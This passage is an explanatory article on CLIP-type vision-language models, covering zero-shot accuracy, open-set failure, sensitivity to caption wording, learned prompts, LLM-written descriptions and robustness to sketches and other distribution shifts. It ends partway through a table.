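Calibration doesn't help when the right caption is missing. In the wolf example, a scale of 67 lowers the wolf's share to 88% and raises the husky's to 12%, which seems more reasonable. But if the wolf caption is removed, the husky still gets 97%. Levine and colleagues' test and correction both assume that one of the candidates is correct.

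### Pictures that match no candidate

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the right name is missing from the list. They gave six models ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs twice, first with all 1,000 category names on the list, then with the right name for each photograph removed, so that every answer was wrong. They checked whether a cut-off on the model's confidence could separate the right answers in the first round from the wrong answers in the second.

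A cut-off mostly failed to separate CLIP's right answers from its wrong ones. CLIP answered 31,023 photographs correctly in the first round. A cut-off low enough to keep 95% of those answers also let through about 34,000 of the 50,000 wrong ones, so only 46.2% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 38.3% if every answer had been accepted. A cut-off strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers right kept only 3.4% of CLIP's correct ones. For LanguageBind, the best of the six models, 58.4% of the accepted answers were right with the first kind of cut-off, and the second kind kept 11.1% of its correct answers.

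This test is hard because the wrong answers outnumber the right ones, which would happen in few applications, and because ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, so removing one breed's name usually leaves several that nearly fit. A missing caption should be easier to notice in a list of unrelated categories. Still, someone who uses CLIP to sort uncontrolled pictures can't rely on low confidence to identify the ones that fit none of the captions.

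For CLIP, the raw cosine similarity was a worse signal than the share, with 42.5% of accepted answers right, even though it doesn't depend on the other captions. SigLIP gives each caption a separate probability, which should let it reject a whole list, but only 52.1% of its accepted answers were right, compared with 43.1% if it had accepted everything.

To give the models something else to choose, Miller and colleagues also added 2,500 random strings such as "braxl" to the list and counted any picture matched to one of them as unknown. CLIP's wrong answers in the second round fell from 50,000 to about 35,000, but its accuracy in the first round fell from 62.1% to 57.3%. Using 2,500 random vectors in place of captions had a much stronger effect on SigLIP. Nearly all its wrong answers disappeared, but its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 21.1%. Adding more real nouns to the list worsened both accuracy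 and the detection of missing captions, so listing every word in the dictionary would not solve the problem either.

### Accuracy in 2021

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that the best CLIP model chose the right category for 76.2% of images when tested on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The original ResNet-50 had the same accuracy after training on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, none of which CLIP used as labelled examples. The right category was among CLIP's five highest-scoring captions 95% of the time. Since ImageNet contains many similar categories, CLIP presumably made a fair share of its errors by confusing one with another.

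Much of the improvement over the 11.5% that Li and colleagues reached came from scale. CLIP trained on ten times as much data, and its image encoder used nearly 100 times as much computation per prediction. OpenAI also trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 on the Flickr collection that Li and colleagues had used, and it matched their accuracy within a day on one graphics processor.

OpenAI then compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe on ResNet-50 features across 27 datasets. CLIP was more accurate on 16, including a collection of videos of human actions, where it led by 14.5 percentage points. On fine-grained tasks, it led by more than 20 points on car models and dishes of food but trailed by more than 10 on flower species and aircraft variants. OpenAI suspected that these differences came mainly from how often each subject appeared in CLIP's training data and in ImageNet.

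CLIP did badly at counting objects and on several specialised tasks, including classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in microscope slides of lymph nodes, recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. OpenAI pointed out that people without special training can count, read traffic signs and sort satellite images reliably. It added that a zero-shot test may be the wrong way to measure tumour detection, since almost nobody could classify the slides without instruction.

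The linear probes help locate some of these failures. On traffic signs, a probe on CLIP's embeddings beat a probe on the best ImageNet-trained model by 14.7 points, so the image embeddings contained a good deal of information about the signs that caption matching didn't use. On tumour slides and counting, CLIP's probe scored slightly below the ImageNet model's and both scored low, so much of the problem there probably lies in the image embeddings.

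### Captions against labelled examples

OpenAI compared zero-shot CLIP with linear probes trained on CLIP's own embeddings of labelled images, on 20 datasets. On average, zero-shot CLIP equalled a probe trained on four examples per category. It also roughly equalled the best probe trained on 16 examples per category using any other publicly available model's features.

OpenAI estimated, for each dataset, how many labeled examples per category a probe on CLIP's embeddings would need to match the accuracy of the captions. The number varied widely, with a median of 5.4 and a maximum of 184. ImageNet needed 16. For flower species and one of the satellite datasets, a probe trained on one example per category was more accurate than the captions.

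CLIP can do better with no labelled examples than with one or two. OpenAI's explanation is that the caption "a photo of a dog" specifies the category, while a single labelled photograph of a dog on a beach could also be an example of "beach", "sand" or "summer". To combine the two kinds of evidence, the researchers tried a probe with a penalty for moving away from the caption weights. The penalty that worked best was often so strong that the probe hardly differed from the zero-shot classifier.

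When trained on all the labelled data, the probe was 10 to 25 points more accurate than zero-shot classification on most datasets. Zero-shot accuracy came within 3 points of the probe's on only five datasets: CIFAR-10, STL-10, Food101, Oxford-IIIT Pets and Caltech101. Both methods scored above 90% on all of these. On ImageNet, the probe reached 85.4%, 9.2 points above zero-shot classification. Since both methods use the same image embeddings and a single weight vector per category, the gap roughly measures how far the caption vectors fall short of the best weights for the task.

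Making the text encoder larger can lower zero-shot accuracy. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained 30 combinations of image and text encoder on 3 million pairs and again on 12 million. With 12 million pairs, zero-shot accuracy rose and then fell as the text encoder grew, for four of the five sizes of image encoder. Linear probes never got worse. A model with an 18-million-parameter text encoder averaged 38.1% over 30 zero-shot tasks, against 37.7% for one with the standard 63 million.

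Char and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning the oversized text encoder fitted the training captions too closely. A stronger penalty on large weights in the text encoder alone more than restored the lost accuracy. CLIP trained on 400 million pairs, and OpenAI did not consider overfitting a major concern at that size, so overfitting probably isn't why CLIP is less accurate with captions than with probes. Their result does show that the text encoder alone can lower zero-shot accuracy while the image embeddings stay just as useful.

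### Comparison with people

OpenAI also compared CLIP with people on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. Five people looked at each of the 3,669 test images and picked a breed or answered "I don't know". They had no example pictures and could not search the internet. They averaged 53.7% accuracy, and CLIP scored 93.5%.

With one example picture of each breed, the people's average accuracy rose to 75.7%, and a second example didn't raise it further. The gain came almost entirely from images on which they had been unsure. Without examples, they were right on 69.7% of the images for which they named a breed. So they had a fairly good sense of when they didn't know the answer, whereas CLIP's procedure has no "I don't know" option.

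The result reflects knowledge of breeds more than eyesight. CLIP had trained on many captioned pet photographs from the web, and the five people were not breed experts. They scored 94% on an easier set of everyday objects, which suggests that they took the task seriously. They also learned far more from one picture than CLIP did, since replacing CLIP's captions with a probe trained on one or two examples usually lowered its accuracy.

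### How much OpenAI had seen of the tests

CLIP's zero-shot scores are probably somewhat higher than a user should expect on an unfamiliar task, though nobody can say by how much. "Zero-shot" usually suggests that a model is being used on a task for the first time. OpenAI admitted that its results fell short of this, because the researchers repeatedly checked CLIP's performance on full validation sets while developing it. These sets often have thousands of labelled examples, which someone with a truly new task would not have. OpenAI also called its selection of 27 datasets "somewhat haphazardly assembled" and said that the selection had developed together with CLIP's abilities.

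Some test pictures might also have been in the training data. OpenAI searched for duplicates in 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. Accuracy on the full test sets was rarely more than 0.1 percentage points higher than on the pictures without duplicates, and the largest difference was 0.6 points, on bird species. The duplicate detector may have missed some copies, but the effect of duplicates on accuracy appears to be small, partly because the web text next to a copied picture often doesn't include the information being tested.

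### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

CLIP-type models have since closed much of the gap to supervised classifiers on ImageNet:

| Model | Year | Parameters in image encoder | Image width in pixels | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2021 | 0.09 billion | 224 | 68.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2021 | 0.3 billion | 224 | 75.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2021 | 0.3 billion | 336 | 76.2% |
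| MetaCLIP 2 ViT-H/14 | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 224 | 81.3% |
| SigLIP 2 g/16 | 2025 | 1.1 billion | 384 | 85.0% |
| Perception Encoder G | 2025 | 1.9 billion | 448 | 85.4% |

The top score comes from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which presents a CLIP-type model from Meta. That score equals what CLIP reached in 2021 with a linear probe trained on all of ImageNet's labels. Google's unreleased CoCa scored slightly higher zero-shot, at 86.3%. OpenAI estimated in 2021 that zero-shot CLIP would need about 1,000 times more computation to match the best specialised models across its whole set of tasks. On ImageNet, the best supervised model of that time scored 88.4%, which is still higher than these zero-shot scores.

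Size explains only part of the progress. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) compared models with image encoders of the same size and images of the same width. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, SigLIP 2 scored 78.2% and CLIP 68.3%. SigLIP 2 was trained on 10 billion images, using the sigmoid loss and several others, including one for writing captions. The data alone can make a large difference. MetaCLIP, Meta's earlier reconstruction of the CLIP recipe, scored 79.2% with a ViT-L/14, against CLIP's 75.5%. Both models were trained on about 13 billion pairs, counting repeats, but MetaCLIP's pairs came from a collection of 2.5 billion and CLIP's from 400 million.

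It also takes more labelled examples to match the accuracy of captions with SigLIP 2 than it did with CLIP. At every size, SigLIP 2 scored higher on ImageNet with captions than with ten labelled pictures per category. The largest model scored 85.0% with captions and 82.5% with labelled pictures. Some of its errors come from ImageNet's labels, since it scored 88.5% against corrected labels for the same photographs.

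A "zero-shot" score can still depend indirectly on the benchmark. Tschannen and colleagues note that DFN, a strong competitor with 83.4% at its larger size, was trained on web pairs selected by a filter that its developers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The model itself was not trained directly on labelled ImageNet pictures.

Progress on other tasks is uneven. The best Perception Encoder reaches 96.9% on pet breeds and 94.7% on car models, but 78.2% on aircraft variants, 75.8% on a satellite dataset that was among CLIP's weak spots in 2021, and 41.1% on a large collection of plant and animal species. Specialised models can do better in their own field. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) found that BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text, outperformed the standard CLIP on images of skin conditions.

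Accuracy also depends on the language of the captions. For *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained on image-caption pairs collected from the web in their original languages, without translation. On a version of ImageNet with category names and captions in 280 languages, their best model averaged 50.2%, compared with 81.3% in English. SigLIP 2, which took 90% of its training pairs from English pages, averaged 40.8% on the multilingual test, although it scored higher than MetaCLIP 2 in English.

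Much of the work on these models in 2026 concerns only their image encoders. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by how well a language model using them answers questions about pictures, and versions of SigLIP 2 hold the first nine places. The language model writes its own answers, so the ranking doesn't measure how well an encoder picks a caption from a list.

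## Why does the wording of the candidate captions change the answer?

The caption embeddings are the weights of CLIP's zero-shot classifier, so changing the wording changes the classifier. If a user changes "boxer" to "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet", the text encoder produces a different vector for that category, while the image embedding stays the same.

The text encoder processes the category name together with the words around it, so new wording moves some captions' vectors further than others. In the diagram example, "a dog" led "a cat" by only 0.003, and a small uneven shift is enough to reverse that lead. If new wording moved every vector by the same amount, no answer would change, for the same reason that the modality gap doesn't affect the choice of caption.

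Poor wording seems to put the caption vectors in the wrong places but preserve the distinctions between categories. *DEFTS* (2026) tested this with bare category names, "a photo of a {class}" and templates hand-written for each dataset. For each set of captions, it projected the image embeddings onto the subspace spanned by the caption vectors, averaged each category's projected images, and assigned every test image to the nearest average. Better templates steadily raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy but made much less difference to this second classifier.

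### Ambiguous names and one-word captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* gives two reasons why a bare category name works badly as a caption. First, the name can be ambiguous. ImageNet uses "crane" for both the machine and the bird, and "boxer", a dog breed in the Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset, could also mean an athlete. Second, most texts in CLIP's training data were sentences about the picture and few were single words, so a one-word caption is an unusual input for the text encoder.

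Naming the kind of thing in the picture should resolve the ambiguity. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 what the categories in each dataset had in common and added its answer to the captions. Adding "land use" raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 40.8% to 48.9% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with categories such as "Industrial" and "Residential". Adding "breed" raised its accuracy on pet breeds from 85.1% to 86.7%.

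They then swapped these words between datasets. On pets, every wrong word lowered accuracy, to between 80% and 84%, as expected if the meaning matters. But calling the satellite images "food" gave 47.8% accuracy, almost as good as "land use". So a gain from extra words doesn't prove that they clarified the category.

### Templates and averaged captions

OpenAI's default template, "A photo of a {label}.", raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points over the label alone. More specific templates often did better. Adding "a type of pet" helped on pet breeds, and "a satellite photo of a {label}." helped on satellite images. Naming the picture's style added as much as 3.7 points on sketches in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026).

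OpenAI also averaged the captions from many templates, a method called prompt ensembling. If $t_{c,j}$ is the embedding of template $j$ with the name of category $c$ filled in, and there are $m$ templates, the category's vector is

$$\bar t_c = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} t_{c,j}}{\left\lVert \sum_{j=1}^{m} t_{c,j} \right\rVert}$$

For ImageNet, OpenAI used 80 templates, including pairs that differ only in whether they describe the object as big or small. The text encoder embeds the resulting 80,000 captions once, and the program then stores one averaged vector for each of the 1,000 classes. Classifying an image therefore takes no more computation than with a single template.

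Because dot products distribute over sums, an image's score against an averaged caption is its mean similarity to all the category's captions, divided by the length of their mean vector. That length is below one whenever the captions point in different directions, so dividing by it slightly raises the scores of categories whose captions vary more. Averaging probably helps because the captions share the category name but differ in their other words. The effects of words like "big", "small" and "origami" partly cancel, and the effect of the name remains.

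Averaging over the 80 templates raised accuracy on ImageNet by 3.5 points over the default template alone. Across 36 datasets, using templates and averaging over them raised scores by almost 5 points over bare class names, about as much as OpenAI gained from a model that used four times as much computation.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, tested single caption templates on the largest SigLIP 2 model. Accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 79.9% for "a origami {class name}" to 84.5% for "itap of a {class name}", where "itap" is internet shorthand for "I took a picture". Averaging seven templates gave 85.0%, higher than any of them alone, and even the templates that did badly on their own improved the average. Comparing each image with every caption separately and choosing the category of the closest one gave only 83.9%.

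A template can also score highest for reasons unrelated to its meaning. For the category "polecat", the origami template was right on 84% of the images and the next best on only 52%, although ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats. Only 32% of the images in that category show what the label says, so the high score probably reflects mistakes in the labels. Volkov and colleagues used the labels to pick the best template for each category, which gave 90.0% accuracy. Nobody could reach this upper limit without the answers, and part of it must be luck.

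### Category names

Most image datasets number their categories and include a file that gives each number an English name. The people who wrote these names didn't expect a model to read them, and the released versions of the flower and German traffic-sign datasets appear to have no names at all. ImageNet's original names come from WordNet, and OpenAI rewrote many of them. In an example from *COOkeD* (2025), OpenAI changed "vault" to "vaulted or arched ceiling", which rules out a bank vault.

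Volkov and colleagues compared WordNet's bare names with OpenAI's names in seven averaged templates:

| Model | Bare WordNet names | OpenAI's names, seven templates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 69.8% | 77.0% | 7.2 |
| SigLIP | 78.7% | 83.0% | 4.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 81.0% | 84.4% | 3.5 |
| SigLIP 2 g/16 | 81.1% | 85.0% | 3.9 |

OpenCLIP is a public reimplementation of CLIP. The newer models gained fewer points from better wording, but they also had fewer errors to correct. Better wording removed about 24% of CLIP's errors and 18% to 21% of the others', so the newer models are nearly as sensitive to wording as CLIP. For SigLIP 2, OpenAI's names alone added 2.4 points, and the averaged templates added another 1.5.

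Published scores are comparable only if they come from the same captions. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) tests each model with bare class names and with OpenAI's 80 caption templates, then reports the higher score. This treats all its models alike, but choosing the wording this way requires the test labels, which a user with unlabelled pictures doesn't have.

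### Paraphrases

Small wording changes that don't alter a caption's meaning can affect accuracy as much as better category names. Zhou, Yang and colleagues reported in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) that adding "a" before the category name raised accuracy by more than 5 points on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Variants of Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, measured this more systematically. They had GPT-4 write 1,000 templates that varied in six ways: with or without an article, "photo" or a synonym, short or long, first, second or third person, verb tense, and positive or negative tone. For each kind of variation, they calculated how far the other groups of templates fell below the most accurate group, as a percentage of that group's accuracy. If templates with "photo" averaged 50% and those with synonyms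 40%, the gap would be 20%.

For zero-shot CLIP, the gap between groups of caption templates averaged 2.3% on ImageNet and between 2.4% and 4.6% on nine other datasets. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, it averaged 13.6%. Replacing "photo" with a synonym made a difference of 22.7% on EuroSAT, changing the caption's length 25.2%, and changing the verb's tense 17.6%. CLIP generally does badly on satellite images, so the winning caption's lead is probably often small and easy to reverse. These figures compare averages over groups of templates, so the differences between single templates can be larger.

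Newer models can fail badly on particular phrasings. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) presents a variant of CLIP that places its embeddings in a curved space. On one dataset, the model's accuracy was 3.3% with the standard short templates and 42.1% with templates that begin with phrases like "a photo of". The proposed explanation, which resembles OpenAI's point about one-word captions, is that the text encoder was trained on phrases of several words, so very short captions were unlike its training data.

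Chat models that answer questions about images have the same problem. *MYOPIA* (2026) tried ten paraphrases of one instruction on German traffic signs, and the accuracy of the chat model Qwen-VL differed by 41.5 points between the best and worst paraphrases. The paper recommends treating any single zero-shot score as one sample from a range of possible scores.

Translating the captions into another language can lower accuracy far more than paraphrasing them. MetaCLIP 2, for example, is much less accurate outside English. Much of that drop probably comes from languages that are rare in the training data, and rewording the captions would not fix it.

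### Learned prompts

Finding good wording by hand takes a lot of trial and error, so Zhou and colleagues automated the search with a method called Context Optimization (CoOp). A text encoder first turns each token into a vector, which has 512 entries in the basic CLIP models. CoOp replaces the vectors for "a photo of a" with 4 to 16 new ones that don't have to correspond to any word, and keeps the category name after them.

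CoOp needs a few labelled images per category. For each image, it computes the softmax over all categories and the cross-entropy loss, then passes the gradient back through the text encoder to the new vectors. Only these vectors change, because both encoders stay frozen. In the standard version, all categories share the same vectors.

With 16 labelled images per category and a ResNet-50 image encoder, CoOp was about 15 points more accurate than hand-written captions on average over 11 datasets. It gained more than 45 points on EuroSAT and more than 20 on textures. On ImageNet it reached 63.0%, compared with 58.2% for "a photo of a" and 60.4% for averaged templates. A linear probe trained on the same images, but without the category names that CoOp starts from, reached only 55.9% on ImageNet.

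People can't read learned prompts. Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entry closest to each learned vector. For pets, they found "fluffy" and "paw", but also "tosc" and "harlan", and the words made no sense together. Even the closest word may not reflect what a vector does. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) notes that the prompts learned by later methods are also continuous vectors with no directly observable meaning.

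A learned prompt can also do worse than an ordinary caption on new categories. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, split the categories of each of the 11 datasets into two groups, trained CoOp on one group and tested it on both, this time with a ViT-B/16:

| Captions | Accuracy on trained categories | Accuracy on new categories |
|---|---|---|
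| Hand-written | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% |

In one example, the learned vectors worked well for scenes such as "arrival gate" and "cathedral" but not for "wind farm". The training loss measures only how well the vectors separate the categories in the training set, so they overfit to those categories. On ImageNet, where the training set had hundreds of categories, accuracy on new categories was 67.9%, against 68.1% for the hand-written caption. On EuroSAT, which has only ten categories in total, it was 54.7% against 64.1%. The comparison slightly favours the hand-written captions, because OpenAI had tuned them using all the categories.

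CoCoOp, the improved version in the table, adds a small network that uses each image to adjust the learned vectors. This recovers most of the accuracy on new categories, though accuracy remains below that of hand-written captions. Because the captions now depend on the image, their vectors can no longer be stored in advance, and the text encoder has to process every category again for each picture.

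### Descriptions written by a language model

Another approach adds information to the captions while keeping them readable. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) used GPT-3 to list visual features that help to recognise each category in a photo. They turned each feature into a caption of the form "{category}, which has {feature}" and scored each category by the average similarity between the image and that category's captions. A user can then see which features matched best, as a kind of explanation.

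Matching images to GPT-3's descriptions of each category was 3.2 to 4.5 points more accurate on ImageNet than matching them to bare category names, depending on the size of the CLIP model. GPT-3 was given only the names, so it could describe the wrong meaning of an ambiguous one. It described ImageNet's "Vespa", a motor scooter, as a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian. It also listed the taste and smell of jackfruit, which no image can show.

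Class names alone are a weak baseline, since OpenAI's templates already improve accuracy by almost 5 points. On ImageNet with a ViT-L/14, *What does a platypus look like?* (Pratt, Covert and colleagues, 2022) reports 75.0% for Menon and Vondrick's method, slightly below the 75.5% for OpenAI's 80 averaged templates.

Pratt and colleagues' method, CuPL, has GPT-3 write whole sentences in answer to questions such as "What does a platypus look like?". The description of a tree frog includes the large eyes that distinguish it from other frogs. On ImageNet, GPT-3 answered five questions ten times each, which gave 50 sentences per category. Averaging their embeddings gave 76.7% accuracy, 1.2 points more than the templates. Across 15 datasets, mean accuracy rose from 73.4% to 74.8%.

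Most of that average gain came from textures (6.5 points), scenes (4.0) and aircraft (3.2). For these, CuPL averaged over at least 20 sentences per category, while the standard method had only eight templates for textures and two each for scenes and aircraft. Part of the improvement may therefore come from averaging more captions, regardless of their content. The ImageNet result is better evidence that the sentences themselves help, because CuPL scored higher there with 50 captions than the standard method did with 80.

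### Random words in place of descriptions

Roth and colleagues tested directly whether the content of such descriptions matters. They replaced Menon and Vondrick's features with random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m", and averaged 30 of these captions per category. The table gives the mean accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 on eight datasets:

| Captions | Mean accuracy |
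|---|---|
| "A photo of a {category}." | 57.3% |
| With GPT-3's features | 58.6% |
| With random words and characters | 58.6% |
| With GPT-3's features for a different category | 55.0% |

Random text helped as much as real features. With two other image encoders, the real features were ahead by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from averaging over variations of the caption, which Menon and Vondrick's method does because it uses several captions per category. Adding random noise to the finished embeddings didn't help, so the variation has to pass through the text encoder. Over 11 datasets, random captions scored 56.3%, slightly better than the 55.6% for 30 of OpenAI's hand-written templates.

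This is strong evidence that an accuracy gain does not prove CLIP used the described features. It also weakens the explanations from Menon and Vondrick's method, since a feature can match an image well without having improved the answer.

But the content of the descriptions does matter. Features from the wrong category lowered accuracy by 2.3 points compared with no features at all, so the features must affect CLIP's text embeddings. Real features also changed more answers than random text did, for better and for worse. When Roth and colleagues combined GPT-3's features with random text and the category type, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.2%.

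Descriptions may help most when CLIP hasn't learned the name. Menon and Vondrick added ten images to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, five of the game Wordle and five of the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. Both became famous after CLIP was trained. When the searches used descriptions, the top ten results for each name included all five images. With the name alone, the top ten included no images of Wordle and only one of the ship. This is only two examples, but random words could not have described a Wordle grid.

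### The descriptions that match best

A program can search for helpful descriptions if people are bad at guessing which ones help. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) trained a language model to write descriptions using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs with a high reward. The reward was the average similarity between a description and real images of its category, measured by one of seven CLIP-type models. They repeated this for six datasets of closely related categories, such as dog breeds and flower species. The reward depends on labelled images, so the resulting descriptions are not zero-shot.

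In 33 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, the 25 descriptions per category gave higher accuracy than OpenAI's 80 templates. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the descriptions by whether they said anything about the category beyond its name. In a manual check, ChatGPT's labels matched the researchers' judgement about 86% of the time. In 26 of the 33 cases, descriptions that said nothing more about the category, such as "Click to enlarge photo of", either produced nearly all of the gain or gave a considerable gain on their own.

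On flower species, descriptions with no information improved CLIP's score almost as much as informative ones. CLIP scored 63.3% with the templates, 72.2% with uninformative descriptions, and 73.8% with informative ones. Among the informative descriptions, those about the flower's appearance reached 66.9%, and those about other facts, such as where it grows, reached 73.5%. On bird species, uninformative descriptions lowered the score from the templates' 51.5% to 46.5%, while informative ones raised it to 52.9%.

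These results fit the training objective, which raises the score of a text that often accompanies a kind of picture, whether or not the text describes anything visible. Web pages that show a flower often give its family and native region, so those words can match photographs of the flower as closely as a description of its petals does.

The best wording also depends on the model. On flowers, CLIP scored 73.7% with the descriptions found for it and 69.8% with those found for ALIGN, a CLIP-type model from Google. Many of the descriptions found for SigLIP resembled photo credits or website instructions. To test the effect of such text, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues added "Click to enlarge." to "A photo of a {class name}." on a set of dog breeds. SigLIP's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.2%, and CLIP's fell from 58.5% to 58.3%. The researchers suspect SigLIP picked up the association from its training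 data, where many of the texts came from software that reads the words inside images.

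## Does CLIP still recognise things in sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar kinds of picture?

CLIP recognises things in drawings and paintings far better than earlier classifiers did, largely because it trained on many of them. But a pencil sketch of a dog has no fur colour, no grass behind it and hardly any texture, so its embedding can be some way from those of dog photographs, while the caption embeddings stay the same. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model learned from and the images it later has to classify.

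### Effective robustness

To measure how a change in the kind of picture affects recognition, researchers collect unusual pictures of objects in ImageNet's 1,000 categories. ImageNet-Rendition contains art, cartoons, sculptures, embroidery and other depictions of 200 of the categories. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of all 1,000.

A model's score on the sketches is hard to interpret by itself, because models that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on sketches too. In 2020 Rohan Taori and co-authors proposed a measure that corrects for this, called effective robustness. They plotted many ImageNet-trained models by their accuracy on ordinary and on changed images, and found that the points lay close to a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in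 Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write it as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on ordinary test images, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the changed ones, and $\beta$ is the fitted baseline. The line is straight only after a logit transform, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ and so stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With $m$ for the slope of the line and $c$ for its intercept,

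$$\ln\frac{\beta(a)}{1-\beta(a)} = m\,\ln\frac{a}{1-a} + c$$

Suppose the fit gives $m=1$ and $c=-1.5$. A model with 75% accuracy on ordinary images has a logit of 1.10, so its expected logit on the changed images is −0.40, which corresponds to 40% accuracy. If the model actually scores 60%, its effective robustness is 20 points. A model with 90% accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to reach 67%, so if it also scored 60%, its effective robustness would be −7 points.

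### OpenAI's test

OpenAI tested CLIP on the seven changed image sets that Taori's group had used. Besides the renditions and sketches, these were ImageNetV2, new photographs gathered by ImageNet's original procedure; ObjectNet, household objects in odd positions and places; ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong; and two sets of video frames. On average across the seven sets, CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on changed images by up to 75%.

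OpenAI also compared its best model with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet, which makes the differences easy to read:

| Test images | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-Rendition | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

CLIP scores higher on renditions than on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the rendition test is easier in that it has 200 categories to choose from instead of 1,000. The ResNet-101 lost about half its accuracy on renditions despite the shorter list. CLIP's 74-point lead on ImageNet-A is partly due to selection, since people chose those photographs because a closely related network misclassified them. Sketches give the cleanest comparison between photographs and drawings because the categories are the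 same. The ResNet-101 scored 51 points lower on sketches than on photographs, and CLIP scored 16 points lower.

### Fitting the model to ImageNet

The linear probe raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but lowered it by 4.7 points on renditions and 2.8 points on sketches. Accuracy also fell on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, barely changed on the video frames, and improved only on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. By the fitted line, a model that gains 9.2 points on ImageNet should also gain on the other sets, so effective robustness fell by more than the raw scores did.

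OpenAI explains this by comparing ordinary ImageNet models to a student who passes an exam by studying only past years' questions. Weights fitted to ImageNet can use any detail that separates the categories in its photographs, including colours and textures that pencil sketches lack. Zero-shot CLIP is not fitted to ImageNet in this way. Even a classifier trained on only 16 labelled photographs per category was less robust than zero-shot CLIP, although it matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

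OpenAI said it didn't know whether the same would happen if training adjusted the whole network rather than only the final classifier. Figures in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) suggest that it often does, to a varying degree. For a CLIP-type ViT-B/16 trained on 2 billion image-caption pairs from the web, fine-tuning, which continues the training on ImageNet's labels, raised ImageNet accuracy from 70% to 81% but lowered average accuracy on five changed test sets from 60% to 58%. For a ViT-B/32 trained on the same pairs, that average fell from 54% to 48%.

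The fine-tuned models still kept most of their advantage. A ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet's labels scored 80% on ImageNet, almost the same as the fine-tuned one, but it averaged 41% on the changed test sets, where the fine-tuned one averaged 58%. So most of what CLIP learned from the web about unusual pictures is in the image encoder, and a classifier tuned to photographs hides only part of it.

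### Captions or pictures?

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways that could explain its robustness: it learned from language, used a contrastive loss, saw several hundred times as many images, saw different kinds of image, and classifies using captions. Taori's group and others had already shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness the same, which is evidence against the number of images as the explanation. Fang and colleagues designed experiments to separate the effects of the other four differences.

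To test the effect of language, they needed the same images with both labels and natural captions. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 training images, and 94% of these texts contained the category's name. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the image-text pairs, and an ordinary classifier with the same encoder architecture on the images and their labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

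These models were weak. The best choice of captions gave 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, so one could object that language only starts to help at a larger scale. A second experiment partly answers this. Fang and colleagues took the 15 million Flickr images with English text that OpenAI had used in its own tests, and trained an image encoder on the pictures alone, by a method that matches altered copies of the same picture. They then taught it ImageNet's categories using only the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained exactly one category name. This classifier used no language model at any point:

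| Model trained on Flickr images | ImageNet | Average on changed sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all the captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
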